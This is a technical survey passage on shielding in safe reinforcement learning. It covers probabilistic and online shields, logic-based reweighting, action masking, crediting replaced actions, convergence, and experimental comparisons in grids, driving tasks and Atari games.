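The worst-case shield combined safety with minimal interference, but Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can in general have both properties when the limit is strictly between 0 and 1. In their counterexample, the limit is 0.5 and the agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a harmless action and one that certainly causes a violation. A policy that takes the violating action in only one of the rooms stays within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both causes a violation every time.

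Now suppose the agent is in the left-hand room and chooses the harmful action. Whether its policy is within the limit depends on what it would have done in the right-hand room, and the shield has no information about that. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with a safe policy that takes the harmful action only on the left. If the shield allows it, it must block the harmful action on the right, which interferes with a safe policy that takes the harmful action only there.

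The designer therefore has to choose which safe policies to obstruct. Heck and colleagues propose building the shield from the agent's own behaviour. Their method starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through the choices the agent has made or tried to make, each with the history that led to it. It allows a choice if the worst policy that the enlarged shield would permit still stays within the limit. The method can also update the shield during use, in which case the shield blocks a new risky choice the first time it comes up and may allow it from the next episode on. Updating the shield in the middle of an episode would break the guarantee, even though each version is safe by itself.

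In one of their tests, a drone had to deliver a package with a total risk of at most 0.2. The agent cared only about reward and, without a shield, crashed or hit another drone with probability 0.24. These are the results for the same agent behind four shields:

| Shield | Probability of a violation | Share of the agent's choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 0 | 21% |
| Limit on the added risk of each action | 0.24 | about 100% |
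| Built during use | 0.16 | 54% |
| Built beforehand from recorded choices | 0.20 | 66% |

The shield with a per-action limit made practically no difference. Both constructed shields respected the limit and were far more permissive than the worst-case shield. However, they can need many recorded choices, and the one built beforehand was still improving noticeably in this environment after 40,000 construction steps.

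All these guarantees assume that the designer knows the probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends the budget to models that give only a range for each probability. *ProSh* (2025) has the agent learn to estimate the risk without a model, but its guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is. Its theoretical results also focus on environments without randomness.

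### Computing risks while the agent runs

The dynamic program covers every state in advance, including many that the agent will never visit, which becomes impractical when several robots share a building. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, observe that an agent often has nothing to decide for a while. A service robot in a corridor, for example, only has to choose a direction when it reaches the end, so the shield can compute the risks of that choice while the robot is driving.

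As soon as the robot enters the corridor, the shield builds a small MDP of the immediate future. The MDP covers every way the other robots might move before the first robot reaches the end of the corridor, with the probability of each, and then a fixed number of further steps for all the robots. For each direction the robot could take from there, the shield computes the lowest achievable risk, and it blocks the directions that are too dangerous. If another robot commits to a route in the meantime, the shield can repeat the calculation with less uncertainty.

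An extended version, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022), tests the method on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each player steers a snake through corridors, collecting apples and trying not to collide with the other snake. Computation time grew exponentially with the horizon. Every calculation took less than a second at horizons of up to 17 steps. At 20 steps, the average was still below a second, but the slowest calculation took about three, and near 30 steps the average exceeded ten seconds. By comparison, Jansen and colleagues had needed about six hours to compute a shield in advance for a similar game, with a horizon of only 10 steps.

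A simple Q-learning agent with an online shield never lost a training game through a collision, even though it picked 60% of its actions at random. After training, it won 96 of 100 games with the shield still on, while an agent trained and tested without a shield won 54.

A second test was less favourable to shielding. Könighofer and colleagues trained neural-network agents to play aggressively, then had each play 1,000 games without a shield. The agent trained without a shield won 870 games, while the agent trained with one won only 698. When both played with a shield, they won 913 and 906 respectively. The agent trained with a shield had learned to play well but not to avoid collisions, because the shield had always done that for it. The obvious remedy is to keep the shield on after training.

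Online shielding also has limits. Könighofer and colleagues cannot guarantee that a calculation finishes in time, so the agent needs a harmless way to wait. If the agent must decide at every step, the shield has hardly any time to compute, and the number of possible futures grows quickly. The agent may also run into a danger just beyond the horizon and be left with only risky actions. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the distance between any two neighbouring decision points. The shield also needs a model of how the other robots choose their routes, and in a hospital corridor it would need a model of how people choose theirs.

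### Reweighting actions instead of blocking them

A shield with a risk threshold of τ = 0.05 allows an action with a 4.9% risk but blocks one with a 5.1% risk. A probabilistic logic shield instead lowers an action's probability in proportion to its risk, and removes the action completely only if it is certain to be unsafe. Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, credit the method to Yang and colleagues and extend it to groups of agents.

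Let π(a | s) be the probability with which the agent's policy picks action a in state s, and P(safe | s, a) the probability that this action is safe. The shield replaces the policy with

π⁺(a | s) = P(safe | s, a) · π(a | s) / P(safe | s)

where P(safe | s) is the sum of P(safe | s, a) · π(a | s) over all actions. This is Bayes' rule: the new policy gives the probability of each action on the condition that the outcome is safe.

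Suppose the robot is in cell 3 and picks each of its three actions with probability 1/3. Going forward is safe with probability 0.72, and waiting and going back are always safe. A randomly chosen action is therefore safe with probability (0.72 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 0.907. The shield lowers the probability of going forward to 0.24/0.907, or about 26%, and raises the probability of each other action to about 37%. The robot's risk at this step falls from 9.3% to 7.4%.

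This correction is mild, and it weakens as the agent favors one action more strongly. If the robot has learned to go forward with probability 0.9 and splits the rest evenly among the other actions, the shield reduces the 0.9 only to about 0.87, and the risk stays at 24%. A shield with τ = 0.05 would reduce the risk to zero in both cases.

Chatterji and Acar prove that the new policy is at least as safe as the old one. For a single agent, the new policy's probability of being safe is the average of P(safe | s, a)² under the old policy, divided by the average of P(safe | s, a). The average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average, so this ratio is at least the old policy's probability of being safe. But the proof concerns only expected safety, so it does not guarantee that any particular step is safe or set an upper limit on the risk.

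In return, the designer needs to supply only a probability of safety for each action, not a model of everything that can happen afterwards. The rules are written in ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts can have probabilities. The agent still takes a dangerous action now and then and can learn from the result. Because the formula has no sharp cut-off, a neural network can learn from it directly. Training adds a penalty that grows as P(safe | s) falls, so the policy itself moves towards safer actions.

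### Norms among several agents

Chatterji and Acar use "safe" in a broad sense that includes keeping a social norm, and test their shields in games about cooperation. In the stag hunt, two players each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. If both hunt the stag, each gets a large reward, but a player who hunts it alone is penalized. Hunting a hare brings a small reward whatever the other player does. Without shields, the agents settled on hares and earned about 2 points per round. With a shield that ruled out hares, they necessarily earned 4, because hunting the stag was the only action left. A softer shield steered the agents towards a fixed mixture of the two choices, which brought cooperation to 58% and the reward to about 2.6.

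In the centipede game, two players take turns to continue, which makes a shared pot grow, or to stop, which ends the game with a quick gain for the one who stops. At the start of training, an ε-greedy agent acts almost entirely at random and continues half the time. Both players therefore continue through a stage only one time in four and reach the fifth stage in about 0.4% of games, so they rarely learn what continuing would earn them. Unshielded agents of this kind collected about 35 points per game on average, with large differences between runs. Agents whose shield discouraged early stopping played all 50 steps from the start and collected 100.5.

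A third set of experiments used a grid where agents could hunt stags together or harvest plants alone. Two unshielded agents caught almost no stags and earned about 14 points per episode. A weak shield, which called for cooperation only when both agents were near a stag, raised the score to 68. A stronger shield, which called for cooperation everywhere, raised it to 387. The agents also went after stags alone more often than before, which carried a penalty, because they now relied on a partner who sometimes failed to come.

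In practice, some agents in a group may have no shield. Chatterji and Acar studied this with a five-player public-goods game. Each player either keeps a coin or pays it into a pot, and the game multiplies the pot by some factor and divides it equally among all five. When the factor is between 1 and 5, the group does best if everyone pays, but each player does better by keeping the coin. Some players had a shield that always made them pay. In this range, groups with more shielded players cooperated more and earned more reward.

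Part of that increase comes from the shielded agents themselves, which had no choice but to cooperate. Comparing two ways of training shows the effect on the unshielded agents. In one, each agent had its own neural networks. In the other, all five shared the same networks, so whatever the shielded agents learned also changed the policy of the unshielded ones. With the same number of shielded agents, the groups that shared networks cooperated as much or more. In the stag hunt on the grid, two shielded agents out of five were enough to put the sharing group well ahead. Without any shields, the agents that shared everything did worst of all, so sharing did not help by itself.

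In most of these games, following the norm also increased players' rewards. The exception was a public-goods game with an average factor of 0.5, where the group loses, on average, half of every coin a player puts in. Groups with shared networks cooperated most in that game too, and the unshielded players followed the shielded ones in contributing, although this reduced their own reward.

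## How does the agent explore and learn behind a shield?

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is not allowed. Alshiekh and colleagues call these preemptive and post-posed shielding. Both stop forbidden actions from taking effect, but they give the agent different experience to learn from.

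### One training step

Suppose the hospital robot is in cell 3 of the corridor, where the worst-case shield lets it wait or go back but not go forward. Without the shield, the agent would pick one of the three actions and correct that action's rating after seeing the reward and the next cell.

With a pre-shield, the step starts with a short piece of code that translates the robot's observations, which may include its battery charge and the address on the parcel, into a state of the abstraction, here "cell 3". The shield looks up that state and returns the allowed actions, "wait" and "back". The agent picks one, and the rest of the step runs as before. A shield with a memory, such as the one for the water tank, also records the agent's choice, because the next list of allowed actions may depend on it.

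With a post-shield, the agent picks from all three actions. The shield passes on "wait" and "back" unchanged but replaces "forward" with an allowed action. The robot carries out the substitute, and the agent observes the resulting reward, the next cell and which action the robot took.

The designer has to choose the substitute action. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, suggest a fixed harmless action such as braking, the allowed action with the lowest risk, or the allowed action that the agent rates highest. Their software library, Tempestpy, provides both kinds of shield as code that sits between the agent and its environment.

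A post-shield is usually easier to add than a pre-shield. It works with any learning algorithm, and even with a policy that is no longer being trained, because the agent needs no information about the shield. A pre-shield needs an algorithm that can accept a list of allowed actions.

### Random picks among the allowed actions

Behind a pre-shield, an ε-greedy agent still explores with probability ε by drawing uniformly from the allowed actions, and otherwise it takes the allowed action it rates highest (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*). If the shield allows k actions, each has a probability of at least ε/k.

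At the treatment-room door, the robot made about 300 random picks in 3,000 visits during consultations. The shield there forbids entering. The expected numbers of random picks that the robot carries out are:

| | Drive on | Wait | Enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pre-shield | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Post-shield, substitute always "wait" | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| Post-shield, random allowed substitute | 150 | 150 | 0 |

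The robot explores as often as before, but the picks that would have gone to the door now go to other actions. If the shield always substitutes waiting, the robot learns more about waiting than about driving on. A random substitute avoids this bias, but Krasowski and colleagues point out that it also makes the agent explore more than its designer intended. Whenever the agent proposes a forbidden action because it rates that action highest, the shield replaces it with a random one.

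The agent can still explore in any state where the shield leaves it more than one action. But Krasowski and colleagues warn that an agent can't learn properly if the shield can verify only one or very few actions as safe.

Some agents choose from a continuous range of values, such as steering angles, instead of a short list. A post-shield can then replace a forbidden value with the nearest allowed one, which Krasowski and colleagues call action projection. If a car may steer at most 10 degrees to either side, every proposal beyond 10 degrees becomes exactly 10. The car therefore tries the limits of the allowed range far more often than the values inside it.

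### Masks in deep learning

Deep learning algorithms usually receive the pre-shield's list as a mask, a row of ones and zeros with one entry for each action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* names two common algorithms with masked versions, deep Q-learning and proximal policy optimization (PPO).

In Q-learning, the mask has to apply in two places. The agent may choose only among allowed actions, and the maximum in the update rule may run only over actions allowed in the next state. Designers can easily forget the maximum. Suppose every step costs the robot one point, it earns nothing, all ratings start at 0 and γ is 0.9. Behind a pre-shield, the robot never goes forward from cell 3, so that rating stays at 0 forever. If the maximum includes it, the rating of "wait" settles at

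−1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1

although waiting forever really costs 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points. The robot would rate cell 3 by an action it can never take there. With the mask in the update rule, the rating falls to −10, as it should.

PPO trains a network that outputs a probability for each action. The network first calculates a score for every action, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. (It is the Boltzmann formula with a temperature of 1.) The mask replaces the score of each forbidden action with a huge negative number before the conversion, which brings its probability to practically zero. The others keep their proportions:

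π_masked(a | s) = π(a | s) / Σ π(a′ | s)

where the sum runs over the allowed actions a′. If the network would go forward with probability 0.5, wait with 0.3 and go back with 0.2, the masked probabilities are 0, 0.6 and 0.4. This is the probabilistic logic shield's formula for the case where every action is either certainly safe or certainly unsafe. A post-shield that always substituted "wait" would produce 0, 0.8 and 0.2, and no longer reflect how the agent weighs waiting against going back.

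The mask must be applied before softmax because PPO makes actions that turned out well more probable, and its updates depend on how probable those actions were when the robot chose them. If a designer removed forbidden actions only after softmax, PPO would use 0.3 as the probability that the robot waited when the true figure was 0.6. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, show that applying the mask inside the calculation gives a valid policy gradient, so the updates push towards higher reward for the masked policy.

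Huang and Ontañón studied games, where the rules make many moves invalid. They compared masking invalid moves with subtracting reward for each one. Training with a mask continued to work as the number of invalid moves grew, but the penalties stopped working well, and the agent sometimes struggled to find even its first reward.

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) describes another problem with leaving out the mask. Unmasked training lowers the probability of an invalid action in the states the agent visits. Because the network uses the same internal features for many states, the action can also become extremely improbable in unvisited states where it is valid. This could matter a good deal for norms that apply only under certain conditions. A robot that learns from many consultations to stay out of the treatment room might also stop entering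 when the room is empty.

### Crediting a replaced action

When a post-shield replaces the agent's proposed action, the agent experiences the result of the replacement. It then has to decide which actions' ratings to correct.

Suppose all ratings are 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9. In cell 3, the agent proposes "forward", the shield carries out "wait", the reward is −1 and the robot stays where it is. The rating of "wait" becomes

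0 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = −0.5

For "forward", the designer has three options. The agent can leave its rating alone, give it the same reward as "wait", or give it a penalty, here −10:

| Credit for "forward" | Forward | Wait | Back | Next proposal in cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | forward or back |
| same reward (−1) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | back |
| penalty (−10) | −5 | −0.5 | 0 | back |

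The last column leaves out random picks. The same reward and the penalty lead to the same proposal at this point, but they diverge soon afterwards. Suppose the robot goes back, which also costs one point, and the rating of "back" falls to −0.5. The next time the robot is in cell 3:

- With no credit, "forward" has the highest rating, so the agent proposes it. The shield makes the robot wait, the rating of "forward" stays at 0, and the agent proposes it again. Only a random pick can get the robot moving.
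- With the same reward, the three actions are tied, and the agent proposes "forward" one time in three. In the long run, "forward" and "wait" end up with equal ratings because they have the same effect.
- With the penalty, the agent chooses between "wait" and "back" and proposes "forward" only when it explores. In the long run, the rating of "forward" ends up 9 points below that of "wait", which is the difference between the two rewards.

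The agent learns from the penalty to avoid the forbidden action without ever carrying it out. The penalty does not reduce the reward available to the agent, because the agent can always propose the substitute directly.

Sources disagree about which option is best. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends tying the reward to the action the shield executed, since a post-shield otherwise disrupts the link between actions and rewards. Krasowski and colleagues compared four ways of learning from a replaced action, using a simulated drone that had to hover in place despite disturbances. The agent could credit the reward to its proposed action, credit the reward plus a penalty to its proposed action, credit the reward to the executed action, or combine the last two. They tested each approach with five algorithm variants and ten training runs per variant.

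When the shield substituted a random allowed action, crediting the proposed action with a penalty worked best, giving the highest reward and the fewest interventions. These agents also outperformed the average of those trained without a shield. Crediting the executed action lowered the reward, whether or not the agent also penalized its proposal. When the shield substituted the nearest allowed action, the penalty again worked best, but crediting the executed action also helped.

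The algorithms probably explain part of this. Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn from any action, whoever chose it. PPO is on-policy and is designed to learn from actions drawn from its current policy, so a substituted action interferes with its learning. Krasowski and colleagues therefore expected that crediting the executed action would suit off-policy methods better. Their averages combine both types of method, so the advice in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* may still be right for Q-learning.

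### Ranked proposals

A post-shield interferes less if it can fall back on the agent's next choice. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent rank several actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked one that is allowed. The shield chooses an action outside the ranking only if none of the ranked actions is allowed.

Suppose the ratings in cell 3 are 0 for "forward", −0.5 for "back" and −0.75 for "wait". If the agent proposes only "forward" and the shield always substitutes "wait" for a rejected action, the robot stands still. If the agent instead submits all three actions in order of their ratings, the shield rejects "forward" and the robot goes back. A complete ranking therefore leads to the same action as a pre-shield, but the learning algorithm doesn't need to accept masks. This also holds for exploration, because if the agent submits the actions in random order, the first allowed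 one is a uniform draw from the allowed actions.

Rankings also let the agent learn more from each step. If the shield rejects all three actions the agent ranked, the agent can correct four ratings at once, one for each rejected action and one for the action the robot carried out.

### What the agent converges to

Q-learning with a table finds the best policy of an MDP if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and reduces its learning rate suitably. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that this result still holds when a shield interferes with the agent's actions, because the shield and the environment together form a new MDP.

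For a pre-shield, the new MDP is the old one without the forbidden actions. For a post-shield, all the actions are still there, but some have different effects. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, write this out. Let φ(s, a) be the action that the filter carries out when the agent proposes a in state s. The new model then has

P_φ(s, a, s′) = P(s, φ(s, a), s′)

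r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a))

In cell 3, "forward" is now an action that loses the robot one point and leaves it where it is. An agent that rates each action it proposes by the rewards that follow is doing ordinary Q-learning in this model. The argument also holds when forbidden proposals get a constant penalty, since that only changes the reward function. When the agent leaves its rating of "forward" unchanged, the argument holds only if the agent also excludes that action from its choices and from the maximum in the update rule.

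The first of the argument's two conditions is that the shield's corrections stay fixed over time. The shield may choose substitutes at random, but always with the same probabilities in the same situation. If it substituted "wait" in the first week and "back" in the second, the same proposal would have different effects, and what the agent had learned about it could be out of date. Some designers deliberately change a shield during training, and the argument does not cover those shields.

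This condition also affects which action the shield should substitute. If the shield picks the allowed action that the agent currently rates highest, its corrections change whenever the ratings do. Ranked proposals avoid this problem because the whole ranking counts as the agent's proposal, and the shield always treats the same ranking the same way.

The other condition is that the agent observes the shield's state wherever it matters. In the water tank, the shield keeps the valve open for at least three seconds. Suppose the agent observes only that the tank holds 50 litres and proposes "close". Whether the valve closes depends on how long it has been open, which the agent doesn't observe. The next state therefore depends on earlier events, and the process is no longer Markov from the agent's point of view. Adding the shield's state to the agent's observation solves this but can make the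 table much larger, since every water level needs separate ratings for each state of the shield.

The corridor doesn't need this addition, because its shield has just one state for each cell. Alshiekh and colleagues show that in such cases the agent can learn from its ordinary observations, as if there were no shield.

If both conditions hold, the agent converges to the best policy among those the shield allows. Oh and colleagues go further and prove that, with a perfect filter, the best policy the filter allows achieves the same reward as the best safe policy. A perfect filter steps in only when an action could take the agent out of the winning region of its real environment. The proof also covers continuous states and actions. It assumes that every episode starts inside the winning region, rewards are bounded, and neither the environment nor the filter changes over time.

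A perfect filter never changes a safe policy's actions, so the policy earns the same reward with or without the filter. The best policy behind the filter therefore earns at least as much as the best safe policy. It can't earn more, because the filtered behaviour is itself safe.

The convergence result is weaker if the shield forbids more than necessary, as the worst-case shield in the corridor does when the floor is never slippery. The agent will find the best policy the shield allows, but it may never deliver a parcel. Convergence also doesn't limit how long learning takes, and deep networks often lack convergence guarantees even without a shield.

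An agent behind a shield still has to interact with its surroundings to learn what earns reward, as Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) stress in *Safety through Permissibility*. They propose that a shield should also block actions that cannot be part of an optimal solution, which leaves the agent with less to explore. However, the designer has to identify these actions in advance, and a mistake could rule out the best policy.

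### Taking the shield off

An agent trained behind a shield may still propose forbidden actions. After training with the same reward for both actions, the robot in cell 3 is indifferent between "forward" and "wait", because the shield always replaced "forward" with "wait". If the designer removes the shield, the robot may drive into the doorway. Penalizing forbidden proposals makes them less likely, but Alshiekh and colleagues note that the final policy may still make them.

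A pre-shield can leave the agent with an even worse policy. In the example where every step loses the robot one point, the rating of "wait" ends up at −10, while "forward" still has its starting value of 0. Without the mask, "forward" is the highest-rated action, so the robot takes it at the first opportunity. If the allowed actions had earned positive rewards, the starting value of 0 would have been harmless, though the agent would still have learned nothing about "forward".

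In the Snake experiment by Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, the agent that had trained behind a shield lost many games when it played without one. Huang and Ontañón, by contrast, report that their agents still behaved usefully after they removed the mask, although playing a game usefully is a lower standard than never breaking a rule.

Switching to a different shield can also cause trouble. Suppose the robot has learned to propose "forward" in order to wait, because the old shield always substituted "wait". A new shield that substitutes "back" would send it back down the corridor, which is safe but not the result it learned to produce. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots for a competitive game, calls it critical to use the same filter during and after training. Its agents train with the filter's corrections and learn strategies that avoid unnecessary ones.

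Some filters are too slow or need too much computation to run permanently. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) tries to build the filter's corrections into the policy by also training it to match the filter's output on a set of examples, most of them close to a collision. After training, the policies ran for 100 episodes without the filter. Among those that controlled acceleration, only the two variants trained without this matching step collided in the scenes used for training. This is good evidence that a policy can learn much of what a filter does, but it doesn't prove that the policy will never cause a collision.

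### What the agent never learns

An agent that never commits a violation never experiences what follows one. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists this among the possible drawbacks of shielding, since visiting unsafe states can help an agent generalise and understand its task. Penalising forbidden proposals doesn't replace that experience. The robot can learn from the penalty that the shield will reject "enter" during a consultation, but not what it would find behind the door or how to behave there.

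A shielded agent may have no experience of the situations its shield prevents, which matters when the shield fails. Suppose a sensor wrongly reports that the treatment room is empty, and the robot drives in on a patient. If it has never been in the room during a consultation, all its ratings for that situation still have their starting values, so it does not rate leaving at once above staying or driving further in. A designer can let the agent practise such situations in a simulation, where intrusions do no harm, or write a fixed procedure for getting out.

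## What have training experiments with and without a shield shown?

If the shield's model of the task is correct, a proof guarantees that the agent will follow its rule, but it takes experiments to find out how fast the agent learns and how much reward it ends up earning. In most published comparisons, shielded agents learned faster than unshielded ones and earned at least as much reward. However, nearly all of these comparisons used small simulated tasks, and in many the shield had an exact model of the task.

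### Recent experiments on grids

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in November 2025, compares two agents trained with PPO on the grid where a second drone tries to ram the delivery drone. One agent trained with a worst-case pre-shield and the other with no shield. The rule forbade the delivery drone from hitting the other drone or a building. Both agents gained reward for reaching the target, lost reward for each violation, and lost a little for every step.

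Over five runs, the shielded agent never broke the rule and converged in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed. Both eventually earned about the same reward. The hard part of this task is avoiding the second drone. Because the shield handled this from the first step, the shielded agent only had to learn a short route to the target.

In June 2026, Pranger and Könighofer published two more comparisons on grids, again with PPO and five runs for each setting. In one, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by an adversary. It gained 1 point for reaching the goal, lost 1 for being caught and lost 0.01 for every step. With a worst-case shield, the agent soon learned to reach the goal and kept clear of the adversary. Without a shield, the adversary kept catching it throughout training, and its reward stayed low. The shield was designed for an adversary that always makes the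 worst possible move for the agent, but this one patrolled a fixed route. An agent can in principle learn to avoid a fixed patrol, so a better-tuned unshielded agent might have done better.

The other comparison allowed some risk. The agent had to cross slippery tiles next to lava, where it slid north or south with probability 0.1. It gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for falling into the lava. Shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 made the agent keep its distance from the lava. With either shield, it earned a high reward early in training and fell in only a few times.

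The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training. Average reward can easily stay high despite such failures. With these numbers, an agent that ends 5% of its episodes in the lava and the rest at the goal still averages 0.9 out of a possible 1.

In both tasks, software generated the shield's model from the grid, so the model matched the grid exactly. The software also lists every state separately, which restricts the method to small state spaces, as Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge.

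### Four tasks from 2017

The experiments of Alshiekh and colleagues are older but more varied. They compared shielded and unshielded agents in two grid worlds, a driving simulation, an Atari game and the water tank with the slow valve:

| Task | Rule | Learner | Effect of the shield on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit coloured regions in a set order, 9 × 9 grid | Don't hit a wall; don't stay on a bomb for more than two steps | Q-learning, ε-greedy | faster |
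| The same with two regions, 15 × 9 grid | Don't hit a wall or a moving opponent | Q-learning, ε-greedy | mostly faster; one variant found a better path |
| Drive clockwise round a block | Don't hit a wall | deep Q-learning, Boltzmann | faster |
| Play *Seaquest*, a submarine game | Surface before the oxygen runs out; otherwise don't surface without a diver | deep Q-learning | none |
| Run the water tank with little energy | Keep the water level within limits; keep each valve setting for three seconds | Q-learning and SARSA | much faster, same final policy |

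(SARSA is similar to Q-learning, but it updates a rating using the action the agent takes next instead of the best one.) Alshiekh and colleagues report no violations by shielded agents in the grids, the driving task or *Seaquest*. They do not state how many runs their learning curves are based on.

The experiment on the larger grid also compared several versions of a post-shield. The only agent to find the best path ranked three actions at each step and received no penalty when the shield rejected one. Agents that proposed a single action or received penalties settled on a worse path. Part of the advantage may come from the extra corrections that ranking allows.

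The result on penalties is harder to interpret because the two experiments used different tasks and learning algorithms. Krasowski and colleagues found that penalties for rejected proposals worked best in their hovering-drone experiment, but neither experiment establishes a general rule.

In the smaller grid, an unshielded agent trained with a very large penalty for violations never reached the maximum reward, although an ordinary unshielded agent and a shielded agent both did. In that grid, penalizing violations more heavily did not work as well as blocking them.

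The driving task is the best test of a rough model. The car moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees, but the shield received only which side of the car was less than 60 pixels from a wall. This was enough because the car needs at least 20 steps to cover 60 pixels, and in that time it can turn by up to 150 degrees. The unshielded car collected more reward as training went on but was still crashing at the end. The shielded car learned faster and never crashed.

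In *Seaquest*, the shield enforced both rules without changing the agent's performance. That is plausible, because the rules cover only when to surface, and the shield didn't help the agent find divers or avoid or destroy other objects. The agent received only screen images, while the shield took the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers directly from the simulator. A robot's shield would have to get such facts from sensors.

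### Agents that see only part of their surroundings

Sensors often leave the agent uncertain about its state. Researchers model this with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent receives an observation instead of the state. Several states may produce the same observation.

A shield for such an agent keeps a list of all the states the agent could be in, given its past actions and observations. The shield allows an action only if, whatever the agent observes next, there is still a way to obey the rule from every state on the updated list.

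Suppose the worst-case shield for the corridor is filtering the hospital robot's actions, and a fault makes it unclear whether the robot is in cell 1 or cell 2. Moving forward is safe from cell 1 but could put the robot on the ramp from cell 2, so the shield forbids it. Moving back leads to cell 1 from either cell, so after that move the robot's position is certain and the shield allows it to move forward.

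Carr, Jansen and colleagues tested shields in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2023). The agent had to avoid certain states and reach a target with probability 1, so the shield kept it out of dead ends as well as forbidden states. To compute the shield, the designer needs to know which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

The six tasks took place on grids. In one, a rover had to cross without running out of energy or hitting an obstacle, and in another, the agent had to escape from a faster robot. According to a 2022 preprint of the same work, the models had between 37 and 5,976 states, and each shield took between 2 seconds and about 3 minutes to compute. Carr and colleagues tried five deep learning algorithms and give the most detail about REINFORCE, which waits until an episode ends and then makes the choices in it more probable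 the more reward the episode earned. They evaluated each agent on ten episodes at a time, but don't say how many times they repeated the training.

They also tested what happens when the shield goes away. In one variant, they switched it off after 1,000 episodes. In another, they faded it out from that point by applying it with a probability that gradually fell from 1 to 0. These are the violations of the REINFORCE agents over 5,000 episodes, averaged across the six tasks:

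| | While learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield faded out | 27 | 5 |

The paper's caption gives these numbers as violations per episode, but an episode can contain at most one, so they must be totals. Without a shield, about 63% of the training episodes ended in a violation. When the shield was suddenly switched off after 1,000 safe episodes, 1,867 of the remaining 4,000 (47%) ended in a violation. The agent had learned some safer behavior during the shielded episodes, but it had hardly learned to avoid what the shield used to block.

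Fading the shield out worked far better. The shield still blocked most forbidden actions, but the agent occasionally took one and lost reward for it. The agent earned nearly the same reward as the one whose shield stayed on. However, fading works by letting some violations through, and even one of the 27 intrusions into a treatment room may be unacceptable.

The list of possible states could help an agent in such a task even without a shield, so Carr and colleagues gave some agents the list as an additional input. It helped them learn, but less than a shield did. The preprint also describes a comparison in a maze of traps. An unshielded agent received its observation, the list of possible states and the shield's list of allowed actions, but was free to ignore them. A shielded agent that received only the observation did much better. Since the unshielded agent had more information, the benefit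 in that maze came from enforcing the shield's list of allowed actions.

### Rules in Atari games

Shields can also correct agents that have finished training. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021), Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues wrote 42 safety properties for 31 Atari games and checked six agents against them. Some properties are hard to satisfy, such as never losing a life. Others require very little foresight, such as not letting a gun overheat or not stepping off a basketball court. The basketball rule is more like a social norm than most rules in this field, because stepping over the line damages nothing.

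All six agents violated 24 of the 42 properties, and only four properties held for every agent. In the full version of the paper, which counts 43 properties, agents with higher scores also tended to be safer, but none of the learning algorithms reached 50% on safety. An agent may play well and still break simple rules because its training rewards a good average score.

This experiment applied the shield only after training, so the results don't show how shielding affects exploration. Before each move, the shield simulated a few steps ahead on the emulator and chose the agent's highest-rated action that had a safe continuation. If it found none, it kept the agent's original choice. In the detailed test, with 30 different starts per game, a shield that looked five steps ahead prevented both agents from violating any of the properties that needed little foresight. Overall, scores rose only marginally,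 which may explain why the agents had not learned these rules from reward alone.

The computation needed grows quickly as the shield looks further ahead. With 18 possible actions, there are 18⁵, or about 1.9 million, sequences of five moves. The shield usually checks only a few of them, because it tries the agent's own plan first, but the worst case still grows exponentially. In the bowling game, the agent throws the ball hundreds of frames before it misses all the pins, which is far more than such a look-ahead covers. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) later used shields during the training of Atari agents, with a learned model in place of the emulator.

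### When a shield speeds up learning

A shield helps most when rewards are rare and a violation ends the episode. Suppose an agent has to get through ten decisions before it earns anything. Each time, one of its three actions ends the episode with a violation, and the other two lead on. An agent that acts at random gets through with probability

(2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.017

With a shield, the agent gets through every time, so it receives the reward almost 60 times as often and can start learning from it much earlier.

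Carr and colleagues measured a similar effect in the maze of traps. Without a shield, a random policy crashed after about 12 steps on average, so it would rarely have survived long enough to find the goal. With a shield, it couldn't crash, and it reached the goal after about 47 steps.

Penalties can also teach an agent to avoid its task. In one of the six tasks, the agent had to cross a grid without letting patrolling robots catch it. It lost 1,000 points if they did, gained 1,000 for reaching the goal and lost one point for every step. The best policy earned 991 points. The learning agent stayed in a corner for all 100 steps of the episode and never reached the goal. It scored −100, which was still better than being caught.

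When Carr and colleagues let the agents see the full state, REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy in all six tasks, even without a shield. Much of the shield's speed-up therefore depends on how difficult the task was for the unshielded agent.

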